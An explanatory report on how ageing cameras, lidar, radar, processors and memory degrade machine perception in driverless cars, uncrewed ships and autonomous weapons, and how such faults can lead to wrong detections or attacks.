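# Ageing vision hardware in autonomous systems and the risk of action on corrupted perception

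## What is degraded machine vision, and how can it lead to a wrong attack?

Degraded machine vision is a lasting loss of quality in the images an automated machine acts on, caused by faults in the machine's own parts. The fault may be a scratched lens, dead pixels in the image sensor, or a memory chip that returns wrong values. Driverless cars, patrol robots and some weapons use images to find objects and choose a response. If nobody notices that the parts have worn, the machine keeps running and may respond to an object that does not exist, overlook one that does, or label a friendly vehicle as an enemy. A car may then brake needlessly, and a weapon may attack the wrong people.

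Most published research on failing cameras concerns road vehicles. Their cameras and software are similar enough to those in weapons for the findings to be relevant, although road vehicles do not have to distinguish friends from enemies.

### The machines concerned

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, will "select and engage targets without human intervention" (*Warfare*, 2026). It has to sort its sensor data into classes. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the weapon's supposed advantages all depend on this sorting, and that the sorting algorithms have systematic limits.

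*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists military systems with publicly documented AI or uncrewed capabilities. These include loitering munitions, which are drones that search an area and crash into a target. One of them, Russia's Lancet, is widely used in Ukraine and reportedly has some autonomous targeting. The list also includes uncrewed ships and submarines, and a border-defence robot, similar to a fixed sentry weapon, that the Indian Army has demonstrated. Not all of these systems attack without a human decision, and a single munition may switch between human-authorised and automatic modes. Naval mines are a borderline case. Critics of the United States' definition of autonomous weapons complain that it is broad enough to cover them. Most mines detect ships by sound or magnetism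 rather than vision, so they matter here mainly as an example of a weapon that waits unattended for a long time.

Machines vary widely in how long they run before a person inspects them. For driverless road vehicles in Germany, the interval may be one day. JD Supra, a legal news service, reported that the Federal Council, the chamber of the German states, approved an ordinance on such vehicles in May 2022 on condition of several amendments. One amendment called for a test drive and an inspection of safety-relevant systems each day before operation starts, rather than before every journey, as the draft had proposed. The ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), has changed since, most recently in May 2026, so the daily check is best read as the Council's position in 2022.

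The Defiant is at the other extreme. DARPA, the American defence research agency, designed this uncrewed ship to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. The design is based on "graceful degradation", which means that single pieces of equipment may fail, but enough spare capacity remains for the ship to meet its full requirements, at 15 knots or more, after that year. DARPA names distributed power generation, podded propulsors and large batteries as reliability measures, but none of these keeps a camera lens clear. The year at sea is still a design goal. Naval Technology reports that the ship was back in the water in February 2026 for final acceptance trials, which include tests of perception and navigation.

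Publicly available figures for sentry weapons, loitering munitions and mines are much scarcer. For a munition that flies only once, time in storage probably matters more than time in the air.

### From the scene to the shot

Suppose the camera of a sentry weapon points at a track and a friendly supply truck comes round the bend. The lens focuses light from the truck into a small picture. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) describes the rest of the camera. Behind the lens is a Bayer filter, a mosaic of tiny coloured windows arranged in squares of two green, one red and one blue. The filter is necessary because the image sensor beneath it cannot distinguish colours. Each of the sensor's millions of light receivers, or photosites, produces an electric charge in proportion to the photons that hit it, and a converter turns the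 charge into a number. The result is a grid of numbers, the raw file, in which each point has a value for only one colour.

The image signal processor turns this grid into a picture. It estimates the two missing colours at each point from the surrounding points, so one bad photosite can spoil several points of the finished image. It also reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. The output is an ordinary digital picture, in the same format whatever the state of the lens.

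The detector comes next. It is a trained model that finds objects and outputs a list, in which each entry gives the position of a box in the picture, a label such as "truck", and a score for how strongly the model favours that label. Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next and passes on a path, with a speed and a direction. The identification step then sorts the tracked object into friendly, neutral or hostile. It may use the label, visible markings, the direction of travel, or identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that signals a vehicle or aircraft to send a coded reply proving that it is friendly. A decision rule checks the result against conditions people set beforehand, such as an area, a time window and a minimum score, and passes on a yes or a no. The action is to fire or to hold fire. Real systems divide this work in different ways and often merge steps.

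If the lens is scratched, light scatters along the scratch and lays a pale streak across the truck, hiding the marking that identifies it as friendly. The detector still finds a vehicle, but labels it "armoured vehicle" instead of "truck". The tracker correctly reports that the object is approaching. The identification step receives a military label, no marking and perhaps no IFF reply, and returns "hostile". Every step after the lens has worked as its designers intended, but none of them checks its input against the original light.

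That case is invented, but the mechanism is not controversial. In *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a systematic review of 65 studies of sensing in autonomous vehicles, Viktor (2026) warns that sensing errors may propagate through every later function. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include a hypothetical military example in their table of risks, in which a system selects a lethal target based on faulty sensors and the operator cannot override it in time.

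### Fault, error and failure

Engineers have separate words for the scratch, the streak and the wrong label. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail, such as the scratch. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one, such as the wrong brightness values along the streak. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault, and here it occurs when the weapon no longer recognises the truck as friendly.

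The number of faults is a poor guide to the number of wrong decisions, because a fault does not always lead to one. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and they stress that many errors never cause a failure. A dead pixel in a part of the picture that shows only sky is a permanent error but most likely has no consequence. A hairline crack in a lens may have little effect in dry weather, then let moisture in and produce the complicated scattering that Possenti and colleagues describe for a cracked lens with condensation.

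*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that a weapon that has failed might still function, "but in a very altered way". It reserves "accident" for failures that harm people whom nobody meant to harm, or that do harm at an unintended time or place. A silent fault, which produces wrong output without raising any alarm, is more troublesome in a weapon than a camera that goes black, because the black camera is obviously faulty.

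Viktor distinguishes sensor failure, in which the sensor has lost a required function, from perception failure, in which the final output is unacceptable, whatever the cause. This distinction is useful when reading test results. A healthy camera can be part of a perception failure if the scene is hard enough, and a worn camera may continue to support correct decisions for years.

### Missed detections, false threats and the confidence score

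Two kinds of detector error can lead to a wrong attack. In a missed detection, the system fails to report an object that is present. In a false threat, it labels a friendly or neutral object as hostile. A false threat leads directly to a wrong attack. A missed detection can also lead to one if the system overlooks a civilian standing beside a genuine target.

A detector can also report an object where nothing exists. Cummings (2026) finds that possible false detections are by far the largest category of self-driving car crashes. The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and the driver behind runs into it. In 50% of self-driving car crashes, another vehicle hits the car from behind, compared with around 30% of crashes with human drivers. Nobody knows what causes the false detections, though Cummings mentions shadows and glare from a low sun as possible causes. The figures don't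 measure the effect of worn cameras, but they suggest that a machine in ordinary service will sometimes act with full force on an object that does not exist.

Each label has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Designers choose a threshold, and the system discards any detection that scores below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a truck scores 0.82 through a clean camera. If a hazy lens lowers the score to 0.55, the system discards the detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would keep the truck but also let through more false detections, such as shadows and bushes.

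A low confidence score is not a reliable sign of a camera fault, as Viktor explains. Low confidence may come from an ambiguous scene, heavy rain, a dirty lens, overexposure, a damaged optical part or a failure in image processing, and the score alone doesn't identify which. A high score is not reassuring either, because a neural network's scores are not automatically true probabilities, so results scored 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

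People train an object detector on pictures with the objects labelled, and it learns to assign each part of a new picture to one of those labels or to background. Camera damage is normally not one of the labels, so the detector still divides a corrupted picture into trucks, people and empty road, as it would any other. A separate health monitor has to detect the damage.

### Three meanings of drift

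Much of the literature calls a system that gets worse with time "drifting", a word that covers three different problems. Here, *s* is the scene, *g* is everything the camera does to it, *x* = *g*(*s*) is the resulting image, and *y* is the correct label. The detector receives only *x*, and it learned to predict *y* from a healthy camera's images.

If the hardware decays, *g* changes, and the same truck in the same light gives a different image. If the environment changes, *g* stays the same but the scenes are new, for example because snow falls, the unit moves from forest to desert, or the enemy repaints its vehicles. If *y* changes, the model may no longer fit its task. A type of truck that only the enemy drove last year may now belong to an ally, so a perfect image of it leads to the wrong answer. The subject here is hardware decay only, and "drift" on its own means a slow change in a part's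 output while the thing it measures stays the same.

Specialists in measurement use "drift" in much the same way. The international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines *instrumental drift* as a change over time in an instrument's indication due to changes in the instrument itself. It expressly excludes changes in the quantity being measured and in any recognised outside influence.

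Machine learning researchers define drift differently from measurement specialists. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) defines data drift as a change in the statistics of the inputs, and concept drift as a change in the relation between the inputs and the thing to predict. Neither definition mentions the instrument. A decaying camera changes the statistics of the inputs, so it counts as data drift, but the same input may now correspond to a different scene, so it can also count as concept drift. The survey *What changes after deployment?* (2026) lists sensor calibration under concept drift, as the only real-world application in that category. One of its examples is a motion sensor whose readings shift with heat. Measurement specialists would probably not call this drift, since temperature is a recognised outside influence. Some writing on autonomous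 weapons even uses "degradation" for the loss of accuracy when the world changes and nobody retrains the model.

A fall in accuracy does not reveal its cause. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) divides a sensor's data into batches in order of time and trains a classifier on the first batch only. The classifier does worse on the later batches, whose mismatch with the first grows irregularly as the sensor ages. But the paper lists "environmental variations" as well as ageing among the causes of this drift. If the environment has changed, the natural remedy is to retrain on new images, whereas a scratched lens needs replacing. Some weapons will underperform even when every part is new. A later UNIDIR report by Arthur Holland Michel explains that the conditions of war make it hard to collect suitable data, so performance in real use cannot always match performance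 in testing.

### Blockage and wear

Mud, fog and glare also spoil pictures, but unlike wear, they go away. Possenti and colleagues therefore separate environmental faults, which for cameras are often transient, from hardware faults, which are typically permanent or get steadily worse. An environmental fault can also cause a hardware fault. A cloth can remove salt water from a lens, but Ceccarelli and Secci note that salt also corrodes the lens and the camera body, eventually enough to let outside substances into the circuits.

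Studies of blockage are still some of the best evidence available about wear, because the detector receives only the altered image, whatever the cause. For each camera failure, Ceccarelli and Secci list the part affected, its input and output, and the effect on the final picture. Their entries for a dirty lens and a broken lens are identical, with light as the input and output and an altered image as the effect. If a smear of a given size and opacity makes the detector miss a pedestrian, permanent damage that alters the picture in the same way should do so too.

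Another, more practical reason is that hardly anyone has collected images from worn cameras. Possenti and colleagues complain that public datasets of difficult driving conditions deal mostly with weather, and Viktor finds that most datasets lack labels for sensor health. Researchers who want damaged images usually have to create them artificially. Possenti and colleagues offer software for this with 94 fault routines, 41 of them for cameras, and up to four severity levels, but they acknowledge that nobody has calibrated those levels against physically degraded sensors.

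The blockage studies therefore apply only partly to ageing hardware. They can show that a certain alteration of the picture harms detection, but not that a lens in service will ever reach that state, or how long it would take. They may also miss the particular effects of slow damage. Mud arrives suddenly and is fairly easy to notice, whereas a gradual fault leaves the system running while its performance slowly declines. Viktor similarly contrasts a fully blocked camera, which is relatively easy to detect, with a small shift in a camera's alignment, which leaves the pictures looking entirely plausible but with every object slightly out of place.

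## How do cameras and other sensors wear out, and how fast?

Image sensors gain permanently bright pixels over time, and researchers have measured the rate in consumer cameras. Engineers know how lenses, mounts, lasers and radar amplifiers wear out but have published few rates. Ageing tests on car cameras suggest that sharpness declines slowly, although most of these tests applied only heat and cold.

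### Five classes of fault

The taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues sorts faults in cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) into five classes by root cause. Hardware faults are ageing, damage or electrical trouble in the sensor itself. Environmental faults have outside causes, such as fog. Calibration faults are errors or drift in the numbers that describe a sensor, such as its focal length or the direction it points in. Software faults occur in the sensor's built-in programs, before the detector receives any data. Synergistic faults arise when several causes act together. Ageing can fall into more than one class. For example, heat can bend a part, which is a hardware fault, or shift the sensor's alignment over many months, which is a calibration fault.

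The software that accompanies the taxonomy has 41 routines for adding faults to camera data, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It labels every altered frame with the fault's class, the part affected and the severity. Hardware, calibration and built-in software faults are so rare in public datasets that most programs for diagnosing sensor faults were trained mainly on bad-weather data. The taxonomy lists possible faults but does not give the rates at which they occur.

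A list for car cameras has the same limitation. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, by Li and colleagues, identified 30 noise factors. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) adapted them for writing safety requirements in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. Under "change over time" they list ageing electronics, a degraded lens, a vibrating mount and pollutants that get inside. Each entry has two or three levels, such as normal, low and high, which makes 36 combinations for a designer to consider. They put scratches under "usage", with knocks and chemicals, which seems sensible because a lens can get scratched on its first day.

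### Hot pixels

A hot pixel is a photosite that reports light even in complete darkness. Its output is roughly

*Y* = *m*(*IT* + *DT* + *c*),

where *m* is the camera's gain, *I* the light that arrives, *T* the exposure time, *D* the charge that leaks in the dark each second, and *c* a fixed offset. In a healthy pixel, *D* and *c* are close to zero. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1 a damaged pixel has *D* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1. With a gain of 1 and an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, it reports 0.11 in the dark. If the camera raises its gain to 4 because night is falling, the same pixel reports 0.44. The result is a bright dot, often coloured because of the Bayer filter, that stays in the same place in every picture and is worst at night.

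In *Hot Pixel Behavior as Pixel Size Reduces to 1 micron*, Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2017) concluded from their measurements that the pixels that seem stuck at full brightness in used cameras are hot pixels with a large offset.

Cosmic radiation seems to be the main cause of new pixel defects. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025), a review of ways to date a photograph from the ageing of the camera, describes an experiment in which researchers kept image sensors on a shelf near sea level, in a laboratory at 3,450 metres on the Jungfraujoch in Switzerland, in an underground laboratory and aboard an aeroplane. Cosmic rays produce neutrons when they hit the atmosphere, and a neutron can knock an atom out of place in the silicon of a pixel. Neutrons were about ten times as dense on the mountain as at sea level and about a hundred times as dense in flight, and the number of new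 defects rose in much the same proportion. Underground, strong defects were 10 to 1,000 times rarer, but weak ones hardly declined, so radiation is probably not the only cause.

Each defect appears suddenly, between one picture and the next, and normally remains for the life of the sensor, though strong heat can repair it. In one experiment that Jöchl and Uhl describe, 24 hours at 110°C removed nearly all the defects, possibly because the heat let the displaced atoms move back into place.

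### The growth law

A group at Simon Fraser University in Canada has spent about 15 years testing more than 30 cameras for hot pixels. Meneses (2021) describes the method in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*. The group covers the lens and takes a series of pictures at each gain setting, with exposures from 1/125 of a second to a few seconds. Software then fits a straight line to each pixel's brightness against exposure time, and counts the pixel as hot if the slope or the starting value is more than three times its standard error. Phones were difficult to test because their own heat makes the pictures noisy, so the group cooled them in a refrigerator at about 4°C for ten minutes and left them there while a computer operated the camera.

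Meneses names 13 of the cameras. Nine are Canon single-lens reflex cameras, with pixels 4.3 to 7.4 micrometres wide, and four are phones, with pixels of 1.1 to 1.6 micrometres. For the common CMOS type of image sensor, the group's 2016 fit is

*D* = 10^−1.12 × *S*^−3.15 × ISO^0.522.

Here *D* is the number of new hot pixels per year per square millimetre, *S* is the pixel width in micrometres, and ISO is the camera's gain setting. *D* is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse cube of pixel width and the square root of gain. With these rounded exponents, halving the pixel width multiplies *D* by 2³ = 8, and quadrupling the gain multiplies it by √4 = 2. Higher gain amplifies weak defects until they are strong enough to be counted, but it does not damage the sensor.

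The phones were a good test of the law because an earlier fit used only cameras with larger pixels, so its figures for pixels below 2 micrometres were extrapolations. That fit had exponents of −3.05 for pixel size and 0.505 for gain, and both barely changed when the group added the phones. Pixels of about 1 micrometre developed defects roughly 100 times as fast as pixels of about 4 micrometres. The overall scale of the predicted rates is less certain, because the leading exponent in the earlier fit was −1.13 ± 0.26. An error of 0.26 in that exponent would by itself change every predicted rate by a factor of 1.8.

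Density can also exaggerate the problem, because sensors with small pixels are usually small. The table applies the 2016 law to a hypothetical eight-megapixel sensor. The middle row uses the pixel size of an eight-megapixel car camera described in a talk at AutoSens, a conference on vehicle sensors.

| Pixel width | New hot pixels per mm² per year, ISO 400 | Whole sensor per year, ISO 400 | Whole sensor per year, ISO 1600 |
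|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 µm | 0.019 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 2.1 µm | 0.17 | 5.9 | 12 |
| 1.05 µm | 1.5 | 13 | 27 |

Each halving of the pixel size raises the defect density almost ninefold, but the sensor shrinks to a quarter of its area, so the total only slightly more than doubles. Meneses worries about self-driving cars because some manufacturers aim for 20 years of use. Over that time, the car camera in the middle row would gain about 120 hot pixels at ISO 400 and 240 at ISO 1600, or one pixel in 33,000. The real number might be lower, because video needs short exposures and many weak defects show up only in long ones, but on an aircraft it might be much higher. If defects increase in proportion to neutron exposure, a sensor that spent all its time at airliner height, far above where most small drones fly, would gain nearly 600 hot pixels a year at ISO 400.

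### Checks on the law

Jöchl and Uhl tested the law on eight consumer cameras, using each in three sessions, about seven and then ten months apart. The observed rates only partly matched the law. For one Nikon camera, the law predicted a growth rate of 3, but the observed rates were 14 between the first two sessions and 9 between the last two. A Konica Minolta showed the most new defects at its lowest gain, although the law predicts the opposite. Two Pentax cameras showed no new defects at ISO 3200, most likely because they automatically hide defects at high gain. The count also depends on the exposure time and on how bright a pixel must be to count as defective, so some disagreement is expected.

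The evidence for steady growth comes mostly from earlier studies. One, reviewed by Jöchl and Uhl, measured 0.035 new defects per month per megapixel. On an eight-megapixel sensor that would be 3.4 a year, the same order of magnitude as the 5.9 in the table. Another found that the time between defects follows an exponential distribution with a constant rate, as expected if defects occur independently and at random. Three sessions are too few to test this properly, although Jöchl and Uhl endorse linear growth in their review.

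Earlier studies had reported that hot pixels are spread evenly over the sensor. Jöchl and Uhl found no clustering in any of their cameras, which fits a random cause such as radiation, but they could not confirm that the spread was uniform. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) cites further work by the Simon Fraser group in which close pairs of defects occurred more often than expected by chance.

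Pairs of hot pixels that are close together matter because colour reconstruction spreads each defect to its neighbours, and JPEG compression then works on whole blocks of the picture. Two hot pixels within a 5 × 5 pixel square can therefore damage an area of 16 × 16 pixels. In an eight-megapixel picture covering 60 degrees, a truck 500 metres away is only about 18 pixels wide, so a badly placed pair could alter most of it. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, calculated that a 20-megapixel camera with 128 hot pixels has a 4% chance of containing such a pair. A later version, *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* (2022), puts the chance at 4.5%.

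By both papers' estimates, a camera with 4-micrometre pixels would gain those 128 defects in 1.4 years at ISO 6400, or in 3.2 years at ISO 3200. These times are best treated as rough, because they are hard to reconcile with the group's own law. If the defect rate rises with the square root of gain, halving the gain should multiply the time by 1.4, not 2.3.

### Lenses, focus and mounts

Streaks from scratches and cracks are worst around bright lamps or a low sun. Haze lowers the contrast of the whole picture and may come from fine abrasion on the outside or from moisture that gets past a worn seal and condenses inside. *Case Study-Optical Forensic Analysis*, by Optikos, a company that sells lens-testing equipment, mentions that lens materials can deteriorate under ultraviolet light and bend light differently afterwards, but the cameras it examined were badly assembled rather than old. A general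 rate for scratches and haze would be of little use, because a camera in a desert and one behind a windscreen are exposed to very different conditions.

Loss of focus is easier to study. A lens forms a sharp picture only at a certain distance behind it, where the image sensor has to sit. If the sensor moves from that position by a distance *d*, each point of light spreads into a disc about *d*/*N* wide, where *N* is the f-number, the ratio of the lens's focal length to the diameter of its opening. At f/2, a shift of 10 micrometres makes a disc of about 5 micrometres, which covers more than two pixels of the car camera in the table. A fixed-focus camera cannot correct this.

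Kühn, Pandey and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of package design of optic modules for automotive cameras*, write that this happens when either the sensor moves relative to the lens or the lens elements move relative to each other. Adhesive and solder hold these parts in position. In a computer model by Pandey, Kühn and colleagues, the adhesive leaves some parts slightly deformed when it hardens during assembly. The model then simulates repeated heating and cooling to study creep in the solder, a slow and permanent change of shape under stress. In accelerated tests by Kühn and colleagues, temperature cycles changed the sharpness, while vibration had so little effect in comparison that they considered it negligible.

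Heat also blurs the image from a new camera. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues (2023) warmed ten production lenses from room temperature to 85°C and found that the contrast of fine detail changed by about 10%. According to the AutoSens talk, which promoted an autofocus camera, the performance of an eight-megapixel camera with a glass lens falls rapidly at around 60 to 65°C, although car cameras have to work at up to 105°C. Heat can also deform the windscreen in front of the camera. Patke and Loya simulated this in *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield* and found significant changes in image quality. These effects of thermal expansion normally disappear when the parts cool, so they are not wear, but an inspector who tests a camera in a cool workshop may miss them.

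Vibration probably does more harm outside the camera than inside it. Shahbeigi and colleagues link prolonged vibration to loosened mounts, and note that vibrating mounts and misplaced sensors tend to occur together. A loose camera blurs the picture as it shakes. If it settles at a new angle, the picture is sharp again, but an error of half a degree shifts the apparent position of an object 100 metres away by 87 centimetres, enough to put a person on the wrong side of a fence. This is the simplest physical form of calibration drift, in which the camera's real angle changes but the stored angle does not.

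### Thermal imagers

Many military sights and drones also carry thermal imagers, which form a picture from the heat that objects give off. In the common uncooled type, each pixel is a tiny resistor whose resistance changes as it warms. Its output is roughly *y* = *ah* + *b*, where *h* is the heat that arrives, *a* is the pixel's sensitivity and *b* is its offset. Both *a* and *b* differ from pixel to pixel and drift as the imager warms up and ages, so a wall of even temperature appears striped or blotchy.

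Most such imagers close a small shutter from time to time and reset *b* until every pixel gives the same reading. A shutter at a single temperature cannot show whether *a* has changed, so some of the pattern may return when the scene is much hotter or colder. The shutter is also a moving part and can stick.

Direct sunlight can also damage an imager, because the lens concentrates it on a few pixels. The heat can change them and leave a ghostly spot or track, which may fade over days or be permanent. A fixed imager that faces the sun's path is more exposed than one on a vehicle that keeps turning. Neither kind of damage has a well-known general law like the one for hot pixels.

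### Lidar and radar

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. As the laser diode ages, its power falls and the lidar stops detecting the faintest echoes. For a large surface that fills the beam, the strength of the echo falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range is proportional to the square root of the laser's power, and a 20% loss of power shortens the range by about 11%. The light detector may also become less sensitive or noisier, and noise can add points where there is no object.

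Scanning lidars use moving parts to sweep the beam. Possenti and colleagues report that wear in the scanner reduces its speed, field of view and resolution, mainly in rotating designs and less in those with microscopic mirrors. Vibration can also loosen electrical connectors or shift the lenses and mirrors, and ageing timing circuits can drop whole frames.

Data on how fast sensors wear out are scarce. In *Accelerated Real-Life (ARL) Testing and Characterization of Automotive LiDAR Sensors*, Kettelgerdes, Hillmann and colleagues (2023) suggest three reasons: manufacturers regard ageing data as sensitive, the sensors are too expensive for most researchers to wear out on purpose, and there is no agreed procedure for ageing them. Their test bench cycles three car lidars between −10°C and 85°C, at six hours a cycle, while the lidars keep running. At every 5°C step, the bench rotates them past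 test targets and records the laser beam's shape and relative power, the dead pixels and the calibration. The paper describes the bench and some sample data, but leaves the ageing results to later work. Those results will not cover scanner wear, because these lidars light the whole scene at once and have no scanner.

Radar has the least evidence of the three, and Possenti and colleagues find its hardware faults comparatively less documented. A car radar without moving parts is mechanically simpler than a rotating lidar, but the amplifier that strengthens the faint returning signal may lose gain, or single antenna elements may fail, which makes the measured angles less accurate. Their source for both faults is a model of an airborne radar, not measurements of old car radars. Because the echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, halving the signal-to-noise ratio reduces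 the range by only about 16%. A misaligned radar may keep its full range and still put every object in the wrong direction, as a tilted camera does.

### Slow wear and long service

There is fairly good reason not to worry about wear in a good camera in an ordinary car. A few hundred hot pixels are a tiny fraction of eight million, and many cameras hide them by filling each one in from its neighbours. This can make defects hard for researchers to study. Jöchl and Uhl report a test in which fingerprint sensors spent 127 days travelling by aeroplane, where radiation is strong, and came back with no visible pixel defects. Either none had formed or the sensors had suppressed them. But a camera can fill in only the pixels that have been identified as defective, and a list made at the factory does not include later damage.

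The best test of optical ageing also found slow change. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging*, put six production cameras through 2,000 temperature cycles, equivalent to 80% of their lifetime under LV124, a German carmakers' test standard. Sharpness rose during the first 250 cycles, levelled off and then slowly declined. At the end, every camera still kept more than half the contrast of a pattern with 60 pairs of lines per millimetre. The best focus had moved from the position for red light towards the one for blue, which suggests the image sensor had shifted slightly forward. The change was small but regular enough for a statistical model to estimate a camera's age from its sharpness curves with an average error of 126 cycles.

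Two other studies also found little wear. *VALISENS* (2025) reports no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration in initial tests under the same standard. In a master's thesis, *Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime*, Alfuqara (2024) subjected a car image sensor to repeated thermal shocks, hoping to predict when it would wear out. The shocks had so little effect on image quality, dead pixels and detection that no prediction was possible.

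However, these results are about temperature, and they depend on converting test cycles to years. The Coffin–Manson model, which Pandey used, assumes that the damage per cycle grows as a power of the temperature swing. With an exponent of 2, for example, one cycle with a swing three times as large as in normal use counts as nine ordinary cycles. The conversion is reasonable for solder, but it does not cover sand, salt, ultraviolet light or careless cleaning. Heat tests are especially poor at finding hot pixels, because a sensor in a test chamber for a few months is exposed to only a few months' worth of cosmic rays, and storage at 85°C considerably reduces the formation of strong defects. *Towards Objective Lifecycle Validation of Automotive Cameras* (2024), a paper from Atlantic Technological University and the parts maker Valeo, describes the methods now used in routine industrial testing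 as subjective and proposes standard test charts to replace them.

It is doubtful that wear is fast enough to matter for the optics of a car camera that gets regular service. For a machine that stands outdoors for years without any, the claim is largely untested. Spacecraft engineers have to plan for cameras that get no servicing. Gallon and colleagues studied camera faults for a mission that would land repeatedly on a comet or asteroid. Each landing can raise dust, which clings to the lens by static electricity, and space missions have no standard way to prevent this. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity dealt with dust by using motion sensors instead of its camera during take-off and landing. The camera teams for earlier missions such as Cassini, Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx estimated before launch how many pixels would break and considered how this would affect navigation over the life of the mission.

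Radiation is far stronger in deep space than on the ground, so rates of radiation damage from deep-space missions do not apply to a sentry weapon or an uncrewed ship. But like spacecraft, these systems have no one on hand to wipe the lens. For a camera on an unattended mast, dirt, leaking seals and a loosened bracket are probably more urgent concerns than hot pixels.

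## How do ageing processors and memory corrupt what a vision model reports?

Even when the camera works perfectly, a vision model can give a wrong answer if the chip running it miscalculates. As a chip ages, its transistors slow down until some signals arrive too late, and the chip stores a wrong number. Worn memory can also return a different number from the one the software saved. Most isolated errors leave the model's answer unchanged. In a simulation of nearly 42 million brief faults, about one in 180 changed the label that a vision model gave to a picture. A permanent fault is more worrying because it can repeat the same error on every frame, and researchers know less about how it affects vision.

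### How transistors slow down

A transistor is a tiny switch that lets current through when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, rises above a threshold. A thin layer of insulation separates the gate from the current, and most of the wear occurs in or beside this layer. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how this wear happens.

In bias temperature instability, a voltage on a transistor's gate traps charge in the insulation and breaks chemical bonds at its edge. Both effects raise the threshold voltage, which partly recovers when the gate voltage is off. Hot carrier injection happens while a transistor is switching, when a few fast-moving electrons gain enough energy to enter the insulation and damage it permanently. Insulator breakdown takes longer, as defects accumulate until they form a conducting path through the layer. At first the path only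 leaks current, but the leak heats the layer and creates more defects until the transistor can no longer switch.

High voltage and heat speed up all three. Babu and colleagues warn that chips in self-driving vehicles tend to work harder than other car electronics, which makes them hotter, and that car chips in hot climates are ageing much faster than expected.

Under constant voltage and temperature, the threshold shift from bias temperature instability grows roughly as *t*^0.17, where *t* is the time in use. By this formula, a transistor reaches half of its ten-year shift in about two months and two-thirds of it in a year. Hot carrier damage builds up more evenly, with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.7. A chip that passes its tests after a year has therefore undergone much of its ageing, but still has a substantial amount ahead.

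### From a late signal to a wrong number

A higher threshold makes a transistor slower. Its delay is roughly proportional to 1/(*V* − *V*ₜ), where *V* is the supply voltage and *V*ₜ the threshold. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ageing raises the threshold by nearly 0.05 volts after about ten years. If the threshold starts at 0.3 volts, this rise makes the transistor about 11% slower with a supply of 0.8 volts and 20% slower with a supply of 0.6 volts. Chips that lower their voltage to save power are therefore more sensitive to ageing.

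A clock keeps the parts of a chip in step. Between ticks, a signal passes through a chain of transistors, and at the next tick a small store called a register records whatever has arrived. The delays along the slowest chain must total less than the clock period. Designers leave some spare time, called the guardband, but ageing gradually uses it up. Once it is gone, the register may record an unfinished result.

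When a chip adds two numbers, it carries from right to left, so the highest bits of the result are often the last to arrive. In the usual 8-bit notation for signed integers, −1 is 11111111, and adding 1 should start a carry that turns every bit into 0. If the clock ticks after the carry has reached every bit except the leftmost, the register records 10000000, which means −128. Real adders use shortcuts for carrying, but Sarmadi and colleagues also find that late signals affect the higher bits more often.

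A simulation of a complete chip for recognising handwritten digits, with four layers of artificial neurons and 1.3 million logic cells, tested the effect of ageing on 500 images. The ageing level was the percentage of time the transistors were under stress. At 0.8 volts, accuracy fell by 30% at an ageing level of 30%, and by up to 70% at a level of 35%. At 0.6 volts, it fell by 55% at a level of 20%. Accuracy drops so suddenly because each layer passes its errors on to the next.

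However, this chip had no guardband. When the researchers lengthened the clock period at 0.8 volts from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds, an increase of less than 3%, accuracy stayed stable almost to the end of the chip's life. The steep losses show what can happen once a chip has used up its timing margin, which a typical ten-year-old chip may not have done.

### Flipped bits and stuck bits

Memory can corrupt a number that the processor calculated correctly. A flipped bit is a 0 that has become a 1, or the reverse, for example because a particle of radiation has hit the memory cell. This can happen even in a new chip. The cell is undamaged, so the error disappears when the software next writes to it. A stuck bit is permanent, and its cell returns the same value whatever the software writes. It causes an error only when the correct value is different, so it may cause no errors until someone loads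 a new model.

Memory cells age unevenly if they always hold the same data, because a stored 0 and a stored 1 stress different transistors. This is a particular problem for a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which normally stay fixed afterwards. An early remedy, *DNN-Life* (Hanif and Shafique, 2021), uses circuits that alter the data on the way into memory and restore it on the way out, so that each cell wears more evenly.

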